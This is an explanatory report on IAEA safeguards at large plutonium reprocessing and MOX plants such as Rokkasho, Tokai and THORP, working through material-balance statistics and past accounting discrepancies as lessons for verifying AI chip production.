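# Continuous IAEA safeguards at plutonium and nuclear fuel plants, and what they offer for counting and checking chip output

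## What inspectors at a plutonium plant have to show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, on whether countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares what material it holds and where, and IAEA inspectors test the declaration by counting, weighing, taking samples, attaching seals and reviewing camera footage. At most sites this work is more like stocktaking than chemistry. The hard cases are the few plants that handle tonnes of plutonium as a liquid or powder, when a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. The largest of these in a country without nuclear weapons is at Rokkasho, a village in the north of Japan's main island. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), is building a second plutonium plant beside it.

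Inspectors at a plutonium plant have to show that the state has not diverted declared material from peaceful use, whether for a weapon or for an undisclosed purpose. They are checking for diversion by the state rather than theft by an intruder. Because the operator may be helping the state, inspectors cannot accept the plant's own records and instruments as proof. A state could take a bomb's worth of material at once or a few grams a day for a year, and inspectors have to look for both.

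Inspectors cannot prove that a country has diverted or hidden nothing, so the IAEA words its findings in terms of whether it found any indication that the country had. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the IAEA first reached its most favourable finding about Japan for the year 2003: it had found no indication that Japan had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

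### From spent fuel to new fuel

In a power reactor, a small part of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium. When the fuel comes out, plutonium makes up a little under one percent of its heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium, leaving out the oxygen and the metal casing). The plutonium is inside ceramic pellets, mixed with intensely radioactive waste products.

Reprocessing extracts the plutonium from spent fuel. Behind thick concrete walls, machines chop the fuel rods into short pieces, and hot nitric acid dissolves the fuel pellets but not their casing. The plant cleans the solution and sends it to a calibrated measuring tank. An organic solvent then draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid, leaving waste that the plant melts into glass. Further rounds of the same chemistry separate the plutonium from the uranium and purify both.

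Reprocessing produces a solution of plutonium nitrate. At Rokkasho, a conversion section mixes this with a uranium solution and heats the mixture until it becomes mixed oxide (MOX), a powder that is half plutonium oxide and half uranium oxide. The uranium gives limited protection, since a competent chemist could separate out the plutonium within weeks.

At a fuel fabrication plant, machines inside sealed glove boxes then dilute the powder with more uranium oxide, press it into pellets, bake and grind the pellets, load them into rods and bundle the rods into fuel assemblies for a reactor. In its January 2026 operating plan, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (2026) outlines a sequence from reprocessing to delivery at a power station, spread over four years.

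At both ends of that path the plutonium sits in assemblies, which are easy to count. The IAEA calls a site where material stays in such units an item facility; reactors and fuel stores are the usual examples. A typical assembly from a pressurised-water reactor is about four metres long, weighs more than half a tonne and contains roughly 4 kg of plutonium. A state would have to remove two assemblies to get enough plutonium for a bomb, and an inspector who counts them and checks their serial numbers and seals has a good chance of noticing.

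In between, there are no separate items to count. Rokkasho is a bulk-handling plant, which means it processes material in loose form. The amount of plutonium in a tank has to be calculated by multiplying the volume of liquid by the concentration in a sample, and both figures carry an error. The starting figure is also uncertain, because reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains rather than measuring it. The safeguards specialists Ehinger and Johnson (2009) explain in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that the first accurate measurement comes only after the fuel has dissolved, in the measuring tank at the front of the plant.

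Their history of the subject shows how the numbers can go wrong without anyone cheating. At WAK, a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe that ran from 1971 to 1990, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering its samples before analysing them. Specks of undissolved fuel stayed on the filter, so any plutonium in them was not counted. Inspectors suspected that this explained part of the gap between what the reactors had reported shipping and what the plant had reported receiving. The specks then passed through the process into the waste, where they caused a second error in the accounts. The amount of plutonium they held is still in dispute, though it was certainly very small.

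### How much, and how soon

The IAEA has two standards for judging what counts as "very little", one for quantity and one for time. The quantity standard, called the significant quantity, is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses in converting and machining the metal. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

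The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. This would take days with plutonium metal and weeks with pure plutonium compounds or fresh MOX. Spent fuel would take months, since the state would first have to reprocess it. Low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors, cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

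| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, including fresh MOX | 8 kg of plutonium | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | three months |
| High-enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

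These yardsticks are demanding at a large plant. In *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, Takubo and von Hippel (2023) cite Japan's power companies as putting Rokkasho's output at 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year if it ever runs at full capacity. That is 825 significant quantities a year, or more than two a day. One significant quantity would be about 0.12 percent of the annual output, so measurements that are good by industrial chemistry standards could still miss it.

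Timing is just as difficult. The traditional way to take stock of a chemical plant is to stop it once a year, flush it out and measure everything. That is too late to meet a one-month goal. At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate about 550 kg of plutonium in a month, compared with about 300 kg in a whole year at Karlsruhe.

### What the inspectors check against

Inspectors start from the operator declaration, the plant operator's statement of how much plutonium it has received, shipped and kept in stock. They then look for ways the declaration could be false.

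The arrangement comes partly from commercial practice. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley, New York, after the United States had volunteered some fuel as a trial. West Valley worked for paying customers, and the settlement depended on how much material it recovered. Ehinger and Johnson recount that power companies therefore sent agents to witness the important measurements and record the readings themselves. Later the agents also sent diluted samples to their own laboratories. The IAEA adopted both practices. In those first inspections, its staff could do little more than watch the operator's instruments and copy the readings. That would catch a clerk who misreported a reading, but not someone who had tampered with an instrument. The main lesson from West Valley was that inspectors needed more measurements of their own.

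The operator and the IAEA divide the plant into material balance areas so that declarations can be tested. For each area, the operator must be able to state what came in, what went out and what is there now. In a reprocessing plant, one area typically runs from the spent fuel store to the measuring tank, and another covers the chemical separation. If the figures for an area do not add up, the difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and someone has to decide whether it is measurement error or missing plutonium. Smaller areas help to show where a discrepancy arose, but they need more measuring points, each of which adds its own error.

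### The duty to accept inspection

Japan has to let inspectors in because it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its own territory or under its control elsewhere. Members do this through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and Japan's came into force in 1977.

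A state with such an agreement may not choose which of its plants to place under safeguards. It has to run a national accounting system for nuclear material, give the IAEA design information about its plants, report its stocks and any changes in them, and admit inspectors to verify the reports. The IAEA must protect any commercial secrets its inspectors come across, and the agreement limits the number of inspection days. In 1999 Japan added the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, mainly to find undeclared activities.

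An international duty of this kind does not bind a private company directly. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority notes that a domestic law restricts nuclear material to licensed users and requires them to keep accounts, report and accept inspections. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation, does most of the daily work on the Japanese side, carrying out state inspections and processing the accounting data. In fiscal 2018 it had about 160 staff and a budget of 3.1 billion yen (around 26 million dollars), which does not include what the IAEA and the operators spend.

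The treaty does not impose the same duty on the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. The big American plants at Hanford and Savannah River separated plutonium for weapons without IAEA inspection, as did military plants in France, Britain and Russia. There is therefore less experience with safeguards at large plutonium plants than one would expect from the number of such plants, and much of it comes from Japan.

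### Rokkasho, J-MOX and Tokai

Turning spent fuel into new fuel at Rokkasho will take two neighbouring plants, though people often speak of them as one. The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of heavy metal a year, and its final product is MOX powder. J-MOX, with a planned capacity of 130 tonnes of heavy metal a year, will make the fuel. Inspectors have to account mostly for radioactive liquid behind concrete at the reprocessing plant, and for powder and pellets in glove boxes at J-MOX.

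Neither plant is complete. JNFL began building the reprocessing plant in 1993 and meant to finish it in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counts 27 postponements since, first because of equipment trouble and then because Japan tightened its safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum reports that work on J-MOX started in 2010. Aomori Prefecture (2024), where both plants are located, reported that the work was about 17 percent done at the end of July 2024.

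JNFL set the current official completion dates in August 2024. It promised the reprocessing plant for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and J-MOX for fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, as World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024) reported. Confidence in the first date has since fallen. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori predicted another delay, while the government's spokesman held to the deadline. By July a senior official of the national energy agency was telling the governor that completion might be late, and the governor asked for a feasible new schedule, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). At a meeting with the energy agency on 6 August, the company undertook to inform the prefecture promptly if the schedule had to change, but announced no new date, according to the minutes accompanying its progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況*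 (2026). A Japan Times article from September, which appears in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), described completion as "repeatedly postponed".

The plant would not reach full production immediately on completion. JNFL's January plan includes no reprocessing in fiscal 2026. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would reprocess 70 tonnes of spent fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, yielding 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, and 400 tonnes in fiscal 2030, when J-MOX would make its first fuel. JNFL expects to reach 800 tonnes a year around fiscal 2032. Jiji Press' *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025) reported that the site already held 2,968 tonnes of spent fuel awaiting reprocessing in October 2025.

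The evidence for Rokkasho's safeguards is limited because the plant has handled real plutonium only in test runs. Between 2006 and 2008 it reprocessed about 425 tonnes of spent fuel, roughly half a year's work at full capacity, before trouble with the furnace that melts waste into glass halted the tests. Inspectors and their instruments monitored those runs, but they have never monitored a year of full production. In 2009, Ehinger and Johnson referred to the "anticipated success" of safeguards at the plant. Seventeen years later, that success has yet to be demonstrated at full production.

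Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai on the coast north-east of Tokyo, offers a longer record. It began work in the late 1970s and handled around 100 tonnes of heavy metal a year, an eighth of Rokkasho's design capacity. Whenever it ran, the IAEA kept an inspector on each of three shifts and sent more for a monthly check of the inventory. The plant has since closed for dismantling. The Tokai site also has older, smaller plants where Japan learned to make MOX fuel.

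When Japan decided to build Rokkasho, it was unclear whether methods from Tokai would work at eight times the scale. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA studied the question in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), with Japan paying much of the cost. They recommended more frequent accounting, instruments that run unattended, seals and cameras, and an on-site laboratory. Ehinger and Johnson credit the forum with shaping Rokkasho's safeguards, but add that some of these measures proved more expensive and technically harder than its members had expected.

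People who want international treaties on AI chips look at these plants because inspectors of chip factories would face a similar task. A limit on chips would achieve little unless outsiders could verify how many a factory makes. Chip factories, like reprocessing plants, run day and night, and their operators keep their methods secret.

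## The material balance and how much it can miss

For each material balance area, the operator does much the same sum as a shopkeeper at stocktaking:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, sends out 7,950 kg as product and waste, and holds 340 kg at the end. According to its records, it should hold 350 kg, so the MUF is 10 kg.

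A MUF (material unaccounted for) of 10 kg could mean that somebody has taken 10 kg, but it could equally mean that a tank gauge reads slightly high. Even when nothing has been taken, a plant's MUF is almost never exactly zero, and in some years it is negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show. Before inspectors can interpret the figure, they have to work out how large a MUF the measurement errors alone could produce.

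### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The usual yardstick is the standard deviation, written σ. If errors follow the familiar bell curve, about two results in three fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and about 95 in a hundred within two. When the errors in the four terms are independent, they partly offset one another, so it is their squares that add up:

σ(MUF) = √(σ(opening)² + σ(receipts)² + σ(shipments)² + σ(closing)²)

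An error of 24 kg in the receipts and one of 12 kg in the shipments therefore combine to about 27 kg, not 36 kg. The total depends mostly on the largest error, which at a big plant is usually in the flows, because far more plutonium passes through in a year than is there on any one day.

A random error differs from one measurement to the next, while a systematic error pushes every measurement the same way. Sampling at a reprocessing plant can produce a systematic error, because some of the liquid evaporates as a stream of air lifts it out of the tank, leaving every sample slightly too concentrated.

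Over a year, a systematic error adds up to much more than a random error of the same size. Suppose the plant receives its 8,000 kg in 200 tankfuls of 40 kg and measures each with an error of 0.3 percent, or 0.12 kg. If the error is random, high and low readings mostly cancel, and the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of tankfuls, to 0.12 × √200, or 1.7 kg. A systematic error does not cancel, so the total is off by 0.12 × 200, or 24 kg. Taking more measurements does not reduce this error, so the operator has to recalibrate the tank or check it against a method that has different faults.

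Systematic errors affect the inventory terms less than the flows. A tank that reads 0.3 percent high in January and again in December adds nearly the same error to both inventories, and the subtraction removes most of it. Little of the error in the flows cancels this way, because the plant measures plutonium as a solution on the way in and as a powder on the way out, with different equipment.

Laboratories normally quote one total uncertainty for a result. At a meeting about the 2010 edition of the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), some experts questioned why the agency did not do the same. The staff who evaluate material balances answered that they need the random and systematic errors separately to add up many results. The IAEA now lists both alongside the total.

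### A year at the design rate

If σ(MUF) is 1 percent of annual throughput, it is 80 kg for a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly Rokkasho's design rate. Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years without diversion, and MUF is normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

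A state that removed exactly 132 kg would still have an even chance of escaping, because half the time measurement error would bring the MUF in below the threshold. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. That makes 3.29 × 80, or 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. More generally, the chance of an alarm after a loss L is

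1 − Φ(1.645 − L/σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a loss of 8 kg this gives about 6 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent chance of an alarm when nobody has taken anything.

| Error as a share of throughput | σ(MUF) | Alarm threshold | Loss with a 95 percent chance of an alarm | Chance of an alarm after an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
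| 1 percent | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg (33 significant quantities) | 6 percent |
| 0.75 percent | 60 kg | 99 kg | 197 kg (25) | 6 to 7 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 24 kg | 39 kg | 79 kg (10) | 9 to 10 percent |
| 0.03 percent | 2.4 kg | 4 kg | 8 kg (1) | 95 percent |

Cutting the error from 1 percent to 0.3 percent greatly reduces the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect, but barely improves the odds of noticing the loss of a single bomb's worth. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold, but with a 0.3 percent error, a threshold low enough to catch an 8 kg loss 95 percent of the time would also set off a false alarm in 90 percent of years with no loss. False alarms interrupt production, and operators who hear too many may start to ignore them or switch the system off (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*).

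The figure of 8,000 kg is on the high side because it assumes that plutonium makes up 1 percent of the spent fuel. With the power companies' figure of 6,600 kg a year, the detectable loss falls to 217 kg at 1 percent error and 65 kg at 0.3 percent.

The same arithmetic is much kinder to a small plant. At Karlsruhe, with its 300 kg a year, a 1 percent error would have put the detectable loss at about 10 kg. Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004, according to CNIC's *Data*, a page of figures from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, and the same calculation gives 8.5 kg. Yearly accounts could come close to the IAEA's goal at plants of that size. At Rokkasho they cannot, because the error grows with the throughput while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. (The difficulty comes from having to measure the product, so a chip plant, which can count wafers and dies, may be able to draw up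 a tighter balance.)

CNIC adds that small discrepancies can accumulate: a MUF below 8 kg every year may exceed 8 kg over several.

### Which error is realistic

The 1 percent figure dates from the 1970s, when the IAEA set standard values for the error to expect when closing a balance at each type of plant. In its 2022 document, the agency acknowledges that it has never revised these values and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago.

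Since 1993 the IAEA has also published target values for individual measurements. It starts from its records of cases where operator and inspector measured the same material, and outside experts review the results. A typical plant laboratory should be able to reach the targets in normal working conditions. For the input tank of a reprocessing plant, the 2022 values are:

| Step | Random error | Systematic error |
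|---|---|---|
| Volume, in a tank at a new large plant | 0.05 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Density | 0.05 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Taking the sample | 0.3 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Laboratory analysis by the more accurate procedure | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Combined, by adding squares | 0.37 percent | 0.30 percent |

Over 200 tankfuls, the random error shrinks to 0.03 percent, so nearly all the remaining error is the systematic 0.30 percent. For the product, weighing the powder adds almost no error, and the analysis adds a systematic error of 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The combined error for input and product is 0.32 to 0.36 percent of throughput, or 26 to 29 kg a year.

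That is close to the 0.3 percent case, but it is a lower limit because it leaves out plutonium stuck in the equipment and plutonium in waste, where sampling alone has a target error of 5 percent. The IAEA has also not yet set a systematic value for sampling MOX powder. Kuperman and colleagues report that Shirley Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's Rokkasho project, worked with a more cautious 0.7 to 0.8 percent in 2006.

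A fair estimate is that good instruments in a new plant should measure the main flows with an error of 0.3 percent, and the 1 percent figure is probably out of date. The error for the whole balance seems most likely to fall between the two, but only a year of full production at Rokkasho could show where. Any error in that range is too large to meet the 8 kg goal, which would require an error of 0.03 percent, about a third of the target for systematic error in measuring volume in the best new tanks.

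### Miller's objection and the IAEA's reply

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990, in a paper called *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, issued it, as *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts. Kuperman and colleagues restate the case. The IAEA's outside advisers had recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with false alarms below 5 percent. At a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a 1 percent error, the smallest loss that meets this standard is 246 kg. (They evidently assume slightly less than 8,000 kg of plutonium.)

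They object even more to the IAEA's response, which was to adopt a second standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements could detect. A plant could then meet the standard even if its margin of error equaled dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium.

James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on reprocessing safeguards, largely agreed. In a talk printed in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), he put the accountancy goal for a plant handling four tonnes of fuel a day at 250 kg. The IAEA had based this goal on measurement capabilities of the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s it decided not to update it, reasoning that a stricter goal would penalise operators who had improved their measurements. Lovett thought an error of 0.3 percent was already attainable, which would have lowered the goal to 75 kg.

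Lovett also pointed out that inspectors were looking for falsified records at the level of 8 kg, which there was little reason to do if the operator's honest figures were uncertain by far more. He still believed that safeguards at reprocessing plants could become effective with frequent balances and more independent instruments. He thought the remaining obstacles were mainly political.

The IAEA left its expected error at 1 percent from 1990 to 2001 without updating it, so the unchanged figure is poor evidence about whether the instruments improved. This weakens one part of the later criticism, in which Kuperman and colleagues cite the figure to argue that there was no progress in measuring plutonium in the process area.

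People on the IAEA's side have mostly accepted the statistics. Ehinger and Johnson write that the throughput and measurement capabilities of Barnwell, an American plant from the 1970s with a capacity of five tonnes of fuel a day, "challenged" the ability to meet the detection goals. In a separate 2009 report, which Kuperman and colleagues quote, Johnson calculated that a 1 percent error at Rokkasho means an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. She concluded that the IAEA needs additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out on random visits at short notice.

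The reply is that nobody should judge safeguards by the yearly balance alone. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes accountancy as a measure of "fundamental importance", with seals, cameras and monitoring to complement it. A state diverting plutonium has to move it out of a tank, through a pipe or a door, and past any monitoring instruments. The agency bases its yearly finding about a country on all of this evidence. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025).

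The reply is reasonable, but the glossary also states that when a seal or camera gives cause for suspicion, inspectors finally resolve the matter by measuring the material. This works well if the suspicion concerns one tank, because 0.3 percent of 40 kg is only 120 grams. If a camera has failed over a stretch of the process for several weeks, inspectors may have to fall back on a balance for a whole area, with all its errors. Kuperman and colleagues add that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover. The chance that a seal or camera would expose a diversion is also hard to quantify, so nobody can simply add it to the 6 or 9 percent from the accounts.

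### Plutonium stuck in the equipment

The bell curve applies to a plant whose managers understand its measurement errors. In practice, the largest gaps have come from plutonium in places where nobody had measured it properly.

One such place is the equipment itself, where plutonium clings to pipes, filters and glove boxes. This plutonium, called holdup, belongs in the closing inventory, but the operator cannot weigh it, and whatever the operator fails to estimate shows up as MUF. Nakamura, Hosoma and Tanaka, engineers at a Tokai plant that converts plutonium solution into MOX powder, explain that a stream of air carries the powder from one glove box to the next. They report that a little scatters each time powder enters or leaves the air line. National and IAEA inspectors checked the deposits every month with detectors placed outside the equipment.

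The best-known case arose at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF), a MOX fuel plant at Tokai that the state-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation began operating in 1988. Kuperman and colleagues report that staff soon noticed powder sticking in the glove boxes. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities.

In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public and asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, as The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported. Japanese officials confirmed that plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a company spokesman said, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

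The IAEA said it had known about the holdup all along. North Korea, then in a dispute with the agency over its own plutonium, called this partiality in a statement that appears in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/452* (1994). But knowing roughly where the plutonium was did not establish how much was there. The holdup measurements contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, which on 69 kg is about 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the IAEA could not be 95 percent confident that no one had diverted 8 kg.

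The agency had wanted the company to cut the glove boxes open and measure the contents directly. The company resisted until the affair became public. It then shut the plant, cleaned out or replaced the old glove boxes at a cost of about $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. The clean-up accounted for about 60 kg, which strongly supports the innocent explanation. The clean-up also took more than two years, while the timeliness goal was one month.

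A French MOX plant at Cadarache had a problem similar to PFPF's. When it closed in 2004, its operator estimated the holdup at about 8 kg of plutonium. During the clean-up, the French Atomic Energy Commission recovered 22 kg and expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg.

Scrap causes similar trouble. In the mid-1990s the Tokai site held scrap containing an estimated 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, and much of the scrap was too impure to measure well from outside. With a 10 percent error on 150 kg, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 49 kg. Chemists can measure scrap much better after purifying it, and in 1998 the IAEA announced that the operator had agreed to a five-year programme to make the material more uniform. The IAEA's 2022 target for sampling error in dirty MOX scrap is still 10 percent.

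### What the reactor ships and what the plant receives

The shipper/receiver difference is the reactor operator's calculated figure for the plutonium in its spent fuel minus the reprocessing plant's measured figure. Unlike a MUF, which compares the plant's measurements with one another, it compares a measurement with an estimate.

Ehinger and Johnson trace these differences to poor reactor calculations and to poor control of material at the front end of the reprocessing plant. Past data from Tokai showed a bias specific to each type of reactor. The IAEA has since adopted a method there that uses data from the fuel manufacturer and the reprocessing plant, and leaves out the reactor's figures, which it cannot verify.

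In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). By then the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). The gap was about 3 percent of output, or 25 significant quantities.

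Just over two months later, the government cut the figure to 59 kg. The science ministry's report of 1 April 2003 accounts for the 206 kg as follows:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Undissolved residue that went into the liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay between reactor and measurement, which the accounts had ignored before 1994 | 29 kg |
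| Plutonium left on the chopped metal casings of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Unexplained | 59 kg |

The largest item has the same cause as the trouble at Karlsruhe. Filters caught specks of undissolved fuel, and workers washed the specks into the waste tanks. By 2002, Tokai had lost 13 bombs' worth of plutonium to waste this way. Better analysis showed 94 kg in the tanks, and another 17 kg had already moved on to the plant that turns waste into glass. Only about 4 kg of this had passed through the measuring tank.

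The ministry called the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and reported that the IAEA had confirmed the corrected figures. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could derive such exact numbers from waste and metal scraps that are so hard to measure. Their doubt about the precision is fair, but it hardly weakens the main finding, since the IAEA's own samples had pointed to the waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* recounts that inspectors took random samples of the liquid waste under a 1996 agreement, and that in 1998 the agency told Japan the results differed from the operator's declarations. The agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

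Independent sampling found the error here, but only about two decades after the plant opened, and correcting the accounts took until 2003. The ministry expressed regret at the delay.

### The leak at THORP

At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England, plutonium did go missing from the process. A pipe feeding one of the two measuring tanks broke, and 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues take these figures from an inquiry by the operator, British Nuclear Fuels. The leak went undiscovered for about nine months, until April 2005.

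The liquid escaped before it reached the measuring tank, so it never entered the plant's measured accounts, and a balance of the later stages would have looked normal. The only sign in the books was a growing gap between the reactors' declared amounts and the amounts that reached the tank. The company's safeguards staff noticed this gap in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The plant's leak detectors, several of which were out of order, had not revealed the leak by then, and finding it took another month.

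European Union inspectors from Euratom, who work to the same one-month goal as the IAEA, had access to the operator's accounts and did not raise the alarm either. In 2001 the company and Euratom had jointly described THORP's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. After the leak, the company said its accounts were meant for drawing up overall balances, not for tracking material promptly, and recommended a separate tracking system. The plutonium never left the plant, but for eight months nobody reading the accounts noticed that it was in the wrong place.

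## Near-real-time accountancy

A yearly balance comes too late to meet a one-month goal, and a plant cannot stop every few weeks to flush out its tanks. In near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), the operator closes a balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs, and inspectors test the series of MUF values for signs of a loss.

Near-real-time accountancy uses the same equation as a yearly balance. The main difference is that the operator has to measure or estimate the plutonium inside the process every month instead of every year, according to *Near-Real-Time Verification Approaches for the Process Area of Reprocessing Plants* (Hakkila, Barnes and colleagues, 1989). The plutonium is usually moving at the time.

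### One balance, step by step

A cycle begins with the choice of a cut-off time, the moment for which the operator will state how much plutonium each part of the area holds. The best time is when most of the plutonium is in calibrated tanks, where it is easiest to measure. If an evaporator works in batches, a convenient time is when it is empty, because inspectors then need only a simple neutron detector to confirm that it holds nothing.

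The operator next collects the readings for every tank. The readings have to be for the same moment, because solution keeps flowing between tanks. If one is from an hour later than the others, some plutonium may be counted twice or not at all.

Some of the plutonium is in equipment whose contents nobody can gauge or sample properly. Rokkasho separates plutonium in pulsed columns, tall vessels where acid and solvent flow past each other while pulses of pressure mix them. The amount inside changes with the flow rates and the concentration of the incoming liquid. The evaporator that concentrates the plutonium solution runs continuously, so nobody can wait for it to empty. JNFL built scale models of a column and the evaporator to develop formulas that estimate their contents from operating data. Pipes are harder to deal with, and *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger,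 2010) recommends that future plants have fewer of them.

Estimates of the plutonium in the columns can be fairly rough without making the balance much less accurate. Hakkila's group modelled ten-day balances at plants of different sizes. At high throughput, errors in measuring inputs and outputs outweighed all other errors, even when the tanks and columns held a lot of plutonium. At low throughput, with a 25 percent error in the column estimate, the columns added more than half a kilogram of uncertainty only if they held more than about 5 kg and the tanks held little. The group suggested that inspectors could often accept the operator's figure for the columns, as long as the operator could not hide a diversion within its margin of error.

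Successive balances give some protection against that kind of cheating. If an operator overstates a column's contents by 1 kg to hide a theft, the next balance opens with the same false figure. To hide the theft of a second kilogram, the operator would have to overstate the contents by 2 kg, and if the thefts continued, the column would eventually appear to hold more than it can.

Inspectors then check the declaration by comparing it with readings from the tank gauges and sending samples from some of the tanks to the on-site laboratory. Hakkila's group wanted inspectors to verify every input and every transfer of plutonium product, but thought random checks might be enough for liquid waste with a consistently low concentration. The last step is to calculate the MUF and add it to the series. The closing inventory then becomes the opening inventory of the next balance.

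A plant has to take shortcuts to close its balances very frequently. THORP, the British plant with the leak, measured plutonium concentrations too rarely to close a full balance even once a week, as Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*. In between, it drew up roughly daily balances using concentrations estimated from the density of the solution. These balances could miss a theft if the thief replaced the stolen solution with another liquid of the same density, until the concentration was next measured.

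### Why Rokkasho planned a check every ten days

Rokkasho planned three checks a month, rather than one, to meet its one-month goal because of the way it takes samples. An automatic pneumatic system collects them on a programmed schedule and can serve only a limited number of tanks at once. For a single monthly check to be statistically meaningful, inspectors would need samples from many randomly chosen tanks, all taken at the cut-off time. Much of the solution would have moved before the system could collect them all.

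The IAEA therefore decided to check the inventory about every ten days and take fewer samples each time. Johnson and Ehinger report that JNFL planned and simulated the procedure extensively, but that the inflexible sampling system was always a hindrance. The system also needs considerable notice, which is awkward for inspectors who want to choose a tank at random and sample it immediately.

The schedule also requires JNFL, the operator, to be able to declare its inventory almost immediately, at any time, even if some figures come from process controls rather than the laboratory. Gauges in the tanks measure volume and density in real time, but not plutonium concentration. An instrument that measured concentration inside the tank would remove most of the difficulty, and Johnson and Ehinger recommend developing one for future plants.

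### Thirty-six balances a year

Three checks a month make 36 balances a year. If Rokkasho handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about 222 kg passes through in each balance period. If we leave out inventory error for now, a random measurement error of 1 percent would come to about 2.2 kg per balance.

The alarm line has to be higher than for a single yearly test, because there are now 36 chances of a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of years, each balance may have a false-alarm probability of only

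1 − 0.95^(1/36) = 0.0014

That puts the alarm threshold at 2.98 standard deviations, or 6.6 kg. If someone removes 8 kg within one period, the expected MUF is 8 kg, or 3.6 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm is then Φ(3.6 − 2.98), or 73 percent.

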